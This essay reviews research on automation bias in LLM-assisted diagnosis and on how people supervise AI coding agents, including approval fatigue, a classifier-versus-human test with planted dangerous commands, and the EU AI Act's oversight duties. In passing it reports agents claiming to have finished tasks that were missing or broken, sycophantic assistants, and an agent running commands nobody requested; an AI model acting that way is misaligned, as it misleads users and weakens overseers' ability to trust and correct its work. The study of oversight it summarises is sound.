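*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. They could use ordinary medical references and choose whether to read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

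Half the physicians saw the six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for errors that were subtle but that trained doctors should be able to identify.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians had to list three likely diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choose one, and propose up to three next steps. A physician could therefore lose points in several places for one wrong idea. The markers did not know which group a physician was in.

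Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). When choosing a single best diagnosis, physicians with flawed advice scored 76.1 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for those with unaltered advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups saw unaltered advice on the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points comes entirely from the three flawed cases, and the gap on those cases alone would be about 23 points. NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors, reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. If the rest were unaffected, the gap on flawed cases was about 33 points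 among those who consulted it.

The physicians still made errors after taking the course, but everyone in the trial had taken it, so the results can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### What the right comparison would be

The diagnosis researchers Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A mislabelled blood test or a mistaken colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. If so, the trial measured the effect of bad information rather than a special deference to machines.

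Separating these effects takes two more groups, one with no advice and one with the same wrong advice from a colleague.

| Wrong AI advice compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Right AI advice, as in the 2025 trial | The harm done by wrong advice, plus the help lost |
| No advice | The harm done by wrong advice |
| The same wrong advice from a colleague | Any extra deference to a machine |

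The first two comparisons can give very different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicians score 75 per cent unaided, 85 with correct advice and 71 with wrong advice. The first comparison, between correct and wrong advice, gives a gap of 14 points, but only four of those are harm, measured from the unaided score. The other ten are the improvement that correct advice would have brought.

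Wrong advice from AI can leave clinicians less accurate than no advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that, in a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points from their unaided baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Explaining the biased predictions barely helped, and accuracy still fell by about nine points. When clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose by more than four points.

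Fewer studies compare advice from an AI with advice from a colleague. In 2021 Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, but labelled some of the advice as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't stop them from following it.

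That result supports the objection. Much of what researchers call automation bias in medicine may be a general readiness to accept advice. But the experiment came before ChatGPT, and doctors who now use LLMs every week may treat the label differently. The distinction matters more for psychology than for patient safety. Unlike a mistaken colleague, who misleads only the doctors who ask, a widely used AI with a fault can mislead every doctor who has a similar patient.

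### How the average can rise while some errors increase

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors up to six cases each and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Forty-three of the doctors first answered alone, then read the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. Their average score rose from 75 to 82 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, scores went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

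A rising average can hide a much larger problem than this, as in the 1999 flight experiment. In the invented example below, the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and doctors working alone are right three-quarters of the time.

| | Cases | Doctor right without AI | Doctor right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 675 (75%) | 810 (90%) |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 75 (75%) | 45 (45%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 855 (85.5%) |

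With the AI's advice, the doctors' total errors fall from 250 to 145. But in the cases the AI gets wrong, their errors rise from 25 to 55. The 30 additional patients they misdiagnose would have been diagnosed correctly if their doctors had not seen the advice. A hospital that tracks only overall accuracy would not detect this increase in errors.

In this example, the AI is still worth having unless losing a correct diagnosis matters more than 4.5 times as much as gaining one (135 / 30). If the AI were wrong a third of the time, it would leave the doctors' overall accuracy unchanged.

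*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on skin disease with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. LLM explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. If these are percentage points, lay people would gain overall as long as the AI was wrong less than about 38 per cent of the time. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation came with bad advice.

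In the trial in Pakistan, half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained planted errors. This high rate lets researchers measure deference with few participants, but also makes the average result look worse than it would with a more accurate AI. So although the trial is good evidence about what happens when ChatGPT is wrong, it provides little evidence about whether doctors should use it.

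### Giving good advice too little weight

Doctors also ignore advice that would have helped them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without an LLM. The median scores were 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access could have closed most of that gap by adopting its answers.

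For the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it.

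The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. In their approach, new evidence should multiply the odds of disease by its strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist thinks the odds are even, then sees an AI prediction that is nine times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If the prediction is independent of what the radiologist saw, the odds should become 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance. A radiologist who gives the prediction half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only three, the square root of nine, so they become 3 to 1, a 75 per cent chance.

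The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both were based on the same X-ray. If both rest on the same shadow, and that shadow triples the odds, a radiologist who starts from even odds should end at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent sure. Counting the shadow twice gives 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

A radiologist who only underweights the AI's prediction still benefits from it, though less than they could, while one who double counts can end up worse off than if they had never seen it. This fits the results, in which the AI helped when it was very confident but did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident.

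Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. That conclusion depends on how these radiologists combined the evidence, which training might change. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the pooled opinions of five experienced radiologists as the correct answers. The findings held up when they defined the correct answers in other ways.

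According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. A doctor can be too suspicious of AI advice in general and still accept a particular wrong answer because it sounds plausible.

### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

Two pilots check each other best when each forms a judgement separately, and the same seems to be true of a doctor and an AI. In the skin experiment, people deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. Columbia DBMI reports that both physicians and lay people did this, and that physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw an LLM's explanation first.

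A result from Everett and colleagues seems to contradict this. The other 27 doctors in their trial read the AI's analysis first and scored 85 per cent, compared with 82 for those who answered first. That overall difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference.

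The likely explanation is that deferring improves accuracy when the advice is good. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent in this trial, and the researchers planted no errors, so a doctor who relied on it would usually do better. The order that gives the better average may therefore be worse for catching the AI's mistakes, and a hospital has to decide whether average accuracy or catching those mistakes matters more. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, on cases that took ten or eleven minutes.

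Doctors' answers can also influence the AI's. When doctors typed in their own answers before asking for the AI's view, the AI's list included all three of their diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's answers, but apparently it didn't always do so. The size of the effect is uncertain, because 3 per cent is puzzlingly low for doctors who had read the AI's list before writing their own. Still, a doctor who wants an independent second opinion should keep their own answer out of the prompt until the AI has given its answer.

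Everett and colleagues suggest that the structured comparison helped produce better results than in the 2024 trial. Participants' greater experience with generative AI may also have contributed. The two trials used the same cases and scoring, but 32 per cent of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent of the later ones.

### Patients who contradict the AI

Doctors eventually find out how some of their patients fare, so they might learn that an AI is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 people recruited online who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the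 drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards the doctors rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers treated the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

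| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | Same for both |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | Same for both |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors had the evidence they needed. In the second experiment, the average participant left about 25 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them recover anyway. But following the labels made the evidence harder to see, because doctors treated so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that only six or seven remained untreated for comparison.

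Some of the doctors may have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70%. The ratings for highly sensitive patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and a doctor who read the question this way would have answered correctly. But this can't explain why the ratings were about 20 points lower for the other patients, who recovered just as often.

In the first experiment, where the researchers measured doctors' opinions of AI, those who rated the system as reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than those who didn't. The researchers had found the same pattern in 2025 among internet users, who were not told that an AI produced the labels. This further supports the objection that people defer to authoritative information in general. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, deferring was also fairly reasonable here. The disease was unfamiliar,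 the doctors knew nothing else about the patients, and medicine trains them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

### Warning lights and responsibility

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without restricting it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one on 72 physicians with AI training. All of them diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three LLMs from different families rated the recommendations, and the light reflected their average rating.

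Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be trivial, large or in between. The trial is reported in a preprint. It tested both signals together, so it can't show which one helped.

The traffic light is also more than a nudge, because it gives the physician new information from three other AI systems. Those systems were well placed to spot planted errors, which ChatGPT had not made itself. They might do much worse on ChatGPT's own mistakes if LLMs trained on similar material tend to get the same cases wrong. A green light on a wrong answer would then make the physician more confident in it. A convincing test would use errors that ChatGPT had made.

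In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) varied what physicians were told about how responsibility was divided between them and the AI's developers. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnoses. Three groups read statements about the division of responsibility and were reminded of it before their final answers.

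| Group | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, and neither had imposing accountability on airline pilots. Sharing responsibility may have made physicians less accurate, but that result could be chance (p = 0.07). The reminder at moments of disagreement improved accuracy by 12.5 points (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

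Physicians in both the shared group and the reminder group agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than the others. Since the groups started out about equally accurate, the reminder seems to have helped physicians choose which advice to accept. It may have worked just by making them stop and look again. No group saw a neutral prompt to reconsider at the same moment, so we can't tell whether the emphasis on responsibility caused the effect.

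Two of the paper's details should be read with caution. It describes simple randomisation, which would put exactly 24 physicians in each group only about once in 900 attempts, so the online platform may have balanced the groups. It also reports that physicians in the reminder group judged their own accuracy almost perfectly, with an average gap between confidence and correctness of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They got 28 per cent of the cases wrong, so a gap that small is only plausible if the researchers averaged each physician's confidence and accuracy before comparing them. A physician could score well on that measure while being sure of the wrong answers and unsure of the right ones.

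The reminder has the same weakness as the traffic light. When the physician and the AI agreed, the system moved on to the next case, so nothing prompted the physician to reconsider if both had made the same mistake.

### Evidence from clinics

Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask a patient. Evidence on deference from real clinics is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10 per cent, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

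By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors were copying an LLM's assessments. The researchers compared notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and a computer could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This is only indirect evidence, because the notes would also be similar if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctor would have written anyway.

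Using AI might also affect how well doctors work without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after it (145 of 648).

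An introduction to a reprint of Gershenson (2025), *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate*, presents this drop as doctors becoming worse at finding polyps on their own. The drop is larger than chance would easily produce, but the study's design can't establish the cause, because the two periods involved different patients and nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI. Other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed.

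Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using it for some examinations, and they may have searched less carefully without it because they were used to its highlights. That would be easier to reverse than a lost ability. The study also covered only a few months and 19 very experienced doctors, so it can't show what happens to trainees who learn with AI from the start. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then measure everyone's detection without it.

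### When a junior disagrees with a senior

Less experienced clinicians seem to defer to AI more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
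|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a department that checked only those cases would not see how much experience mattered. In the skin experiment, medical students also deferred to wrong advice more than practising physicians did.

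Clinicians in these experiments answered alone. On a ward, a junior doctor often has a senior colleague who disagrees, and AI advice could make it easier or harder for the junior to object. Suppose the junior answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time and the senior 95 per cent, with independent mistakes. As with the first officer and captain earlier, the senior is right in about 83 per cent of their disagreements. Suppose they also have advice from an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs.

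| Situation | Chance that the junior is right |
|---|---|
| Junior and senior disagree, no AI | 17% |
| AI independently agrees with the junior | 65% |
| AI agrees with the senior | 2% |
| Junior simply repeats the AI's answer | 32% |

If the junior clinician and the AI reach the same answer separately, the junior has good reason to press the point. If the junior read the AI's answer first and adopted it, their agreement counts as only one opinion, and the senior clinician is still more likely to be right. The senior can't tell which of these happened unless the junior explains, for example by saying, "I thought this was a clot before I checked, and the AI suggested it too."

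The junior's silence in the third row could put the patient at risk. The AI's agreement with the senior is a strong reason to keep quiet only if the two make mistakes independently, and the calculation is based on that assumption. If the senior typed in a summary that left out the symptom worrying the junior, the AI's agreement would be almost no evidence that the senior was right. The junior would do better to give the AI the missing symptom and ask again.

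The social effects are harder to predict. Pointing to an AI's answer might let a junior clinician question a decision without seeming to challenge the person who made it. It might also annoy a senior who distrusts AI. If the AI's advice matched the senior's view, the junior might face two authorities instead of one. Researchers could test this with a simulation like the one in which a supervisor refused to allow an urgent caesarean. They would randomly assign residents to AI advice that supported them, AI advice that supported the supervisor, or no AI advice, and record whether the resident objected and whether the supervisor listened.

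## People supervising AI agents, and what the law asks of them

Someone supervising an AI agent may have to judge dozens of actions in an hour, nearly all of them harmless, while doing other work, whereas a junior doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis has one answer to check against the patient's notes. Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from software developers, who were among the first to use them every day. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a program until it marks the task as finished, and it may pause for the user's approval.

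### Dozens of decisions in place of one

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites research on 6,000 sessions in which agents made more than 355,000 tool calls (single uses of other software, such as running a command or opening a file). Agents averaged about 59 calls per session, so a developer who spent 20 seconds examining each one would add about 20 minutes to the average session.

People who supervise other kinds of AI have the same problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

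An agent's speed matters most when nobody can undo its action. It can delete a folder faster than a person can read the command, so the supervisor can prevent the loss only by stopping the command before it runs. But dangerous requests are rare. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a developer approves 300 a day (both numbers are invented), the developer will see a dangerous request about once every 33 working days.

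Supervisors also have to judge work they didn't watch. A developer who returns after an hour finds the changed code and the agent's own summary, and has to catch up much as a pilot does when an autopilot disconnects. Neither is a complete record. If the agent opened a file of passwords, for example, the code may not show it. A log kept by separate software would, but in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), only 20 per cent said they logged or audited agents' actions. Forty-one per cent said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

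### How people approve and interrupt agents

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automatic classifier that blocks actions it rates as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of requests. The company's engineers write in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

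A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve the same share if 97 per cent of requests were harmless. Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a practice environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal request. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

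These testers would also have added little to the classifier. They refused about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that it blocked, but only six of the 116 (5 per cent) that it let through. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. That looks like fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests before seeing one, which would exaggerate the decline in refusals.

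Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the testers had no work of their own to protect. The company gives no false-alarm rate for this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. These problems make the comparison with the classifier uncertain, but they don't easily explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

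People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests, though this may be because plans give people more to disagree with. Still, supervisors are probably more useful when they have to answer a few important questions than hundreds of trivial ones.

In the developer survey, people who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70 per cent against 43). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often developers used agents and how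 long they had been using them.

Knowing about a risk is therefore not enough to make people check for it. But the developers were describing their own habits, and those who follow security news may be more honest about skipping checks. The sample isn't representative either, since the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 per cent of the agent's steps. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.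 This could be good supervision, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems they missed.

Developers interrupt agents mostly to correct their course. In the survey, 65 per cent said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent when it was about to run a risky command. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions, a user asked for a change to a text file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

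Much of the work of supervising an agent comes before it starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, planned the task with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

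### Checks that miss the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when passing tests are misleading. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills used a coding agent for six short tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a "silent" fault that the tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

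Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded, so asking supervisors whether they are sure would do little to show whether they had succeeded.

Hardly anyone relied on the supplied tests alone. The table shows how far each attempt got.

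| Stage | Attempts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Code had a silent fault | 71 | |
| Participant checked beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 92% |
| Participant checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 62% |
| The check produced evidence of the fault | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised the fault | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

They fixed the other two faults without a targeted check. As in the chain from cue to action, losses accumulated at every stage, but the largest came when people chose what to check. In one task, code meant to calculate a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. A supervisor told to "check more carefully" may only repeat a test that can't find the fault.

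Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed. This doesn't prove that slower checking works, because fixing a fault takes time too.

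After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and their success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. Practice could explain some of that rise. One participant said the results had suggested "a trap in the questions". Supervisors at work rarely get this kind of feedback, because nobody tells them about a fault that hasn't yet caused trouble.

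Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 (9 per cent) when a correct task came in between. Fading vigilance can't fully explain this, because it should only have returned the rate to about 39 per cent, the rate among people who hadn't yet met a visible failure in that half of the study. Only six people had a correct task in between, and chance or harder tasks may account for much of the drop.

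The study shows that people miss faults in an agent's work while feeling sure of that work. It had no group that wrote or checked code without an agent, so it doesn't show whether people miss more faults in an agent's work than in a colleague's.

### What carries over from human teams

The resemblance between an AI agent and a human colleague is closer for some problems than for others.

| Problem in human teams | Equivalent with an AI agent | What supports the comparison |
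|---|---|---|
| Deferring to a senior | The agent has no rank, but people may credit it with expertise | Experiments with AI advice; analogy for agents |
| Fear of punishment | The agent can't punish anyone, but an employer can penalise slow work | Interviews about time pressure; otherwise analogy |
| A junior withholding doubts | The model agrees with its user | Experiments on models; analogy for the cause |
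| Different pictures of the situation | The agent misunderstands the request | Surveys of developers |
| Tiring of frequent alarms | Approving requests without reading them | One company's experiment |
| Colleagues with the same blind spots | Models with the same blind spots | Measurements for different models; inference for copies |

People can defer to advisers who don't outrank them. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from a human expert or an AI. Of the three explanations for deference, reasonable inference best explains deference to AI agents. A developer who hasn't read the code may assume that the agent had a good reason for an odd choice, just as the first officer at Lubbock assumed her captain had. Obedience is the weakest explanation because the agent asks for permission rather than giving orders.

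Users feel almost no embarrassment when they question an agent, so training in assertiveness seems unlikely to help much here, though nobody appears to have tested this. Time pressure is more likely to stop them from questioning it. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted accepting lower quality when in a hurry. An employer who rewards the number of finished tasks gives staff a reason to approve an agent's work quickly, even while telling them to be careful.

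In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, in five AI assistants. They thought that training on people's ratings contributed, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. The user of a sycophantic model is in the position of a captain whose first officer withholds a doubt. Leaders can reduce a junior's fear by promising not to punish anyone, but there is no reason to expect that promise to make a model more accurate. It makes more sense to ask the model for problems before revealing the answer one hopes for, since doctors who typed in their own diagnoses tended to get the same diagnoses back.

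Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, extends the idea of a shared mental model to people and AI, arguing that they need a common understanding of the task, the equipment, each other's abilities and who does what. This is largely an analogy, but developers report the problem it predicts. Misunderstood tasks were their most common reason for intervening, and 57 per cent wanted agents to stop and check when instructions were ambiguous.

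Copies of one model are likely to share errors, which makes them weak checks on one another. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 416 people and two different AI models to questions such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. The correlation is probably higher between copies of one model, although the study didn't measure this.

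Human judgement can therefore add something, but not if it follows the AI's. On questions that one of the models got wrong, groups of three people working without a model's answers were right 37 per cent of the time. When the raters could see possible answers from a model, that fell to 21 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison can't establish cause, but it fits the clinical trials, in which the doctors who most needed an independent opinion had already read the AI's.

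### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if four conditions hold. The person must be able to change what happens (causal power) and know enough to recognise the risk and deal with it (epistemic access). They must also have self-control, which fatigue or alcohol can take away, and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

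A permission button alone may not meet all of these conditions. A developer who can click "reject" has causal power, but lacks epistemic access if the request shows only a long command they don't understand. By the fiftieth request, their self-control may also be weakening. A developer whose bonus depends on speed may no longer intend to look closely.

Sterz and colleagues treat the conditions as both necessary and sufficient, which makes epistemic access hard to judge. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had the code, the requirements and a way to run tests, yet missed most of the silent faults. One could say they lacked epistemic access because they didn't understand the code well enough, but if the only sign of this is a missed fault, the condition explains no more than "loss of situation awareness" does after an accident. An employer would have to measure understanding beforehand,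 for example by asking supervisors to predict what the program will do with an unusual input.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by its result, a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation can test this by planting errors and counting how many its supervisors catch, as Anthropic did. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but the count gives the organisation a measure of oversight when its only evidence might otherwise be a supervisor's job title.

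Their framework separates the task from its oversight, then divides oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient. Developers would watch for a decline in accuracy across thousands of patients, and a compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual duties. The layers matter because some faults can't be seen in any single case. A radiologist who sees ten patients a day can't tell that a system has begun to miss 3 per cent of tumours instead of 2.

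Giving someone the job of oversight without the power to do it can also weaken their sense of responsibility. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash, which seems a fair judgement. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they can't prevent.

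### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these conditions legal duties. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some police work, so Article 14 usually does not cover an ordinary coding agent. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

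Under Article 14, which names automation bias, providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. Awareness alone seems to be weak protection. In Skitka's experiment, telling students to verify every instruction didn't significantly reduce the number of wrong ones they followed, and physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that a duty aimed at providers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Even if a provider puts a warning in the manual, the employer still decides how many cases each person must review in an hour.

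The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This makes wrongful stops less likely, but it doesn't catch matches that the system missed. The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. As with other double-checks, the second person adds little if they have already seen the first person's answer. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users, on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate.

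None of these duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Whether oversight duties excuse bad systems

In a 2022 paper, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore fail to help and also do harm. They let an agency justify buying a flawed system by saying that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when the system goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to submit both claims to public review.

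Newer evidence supports the first part of his argument. People who approve seven in eight dangerous commands, or hand over faulty code with high confidence, are too weak a safeguard to justify a risky system. His claim that oversight rules encourage governments to adopt bad systems is harder to establish, because that would require comparing what similar agencies buy with and without such rules.

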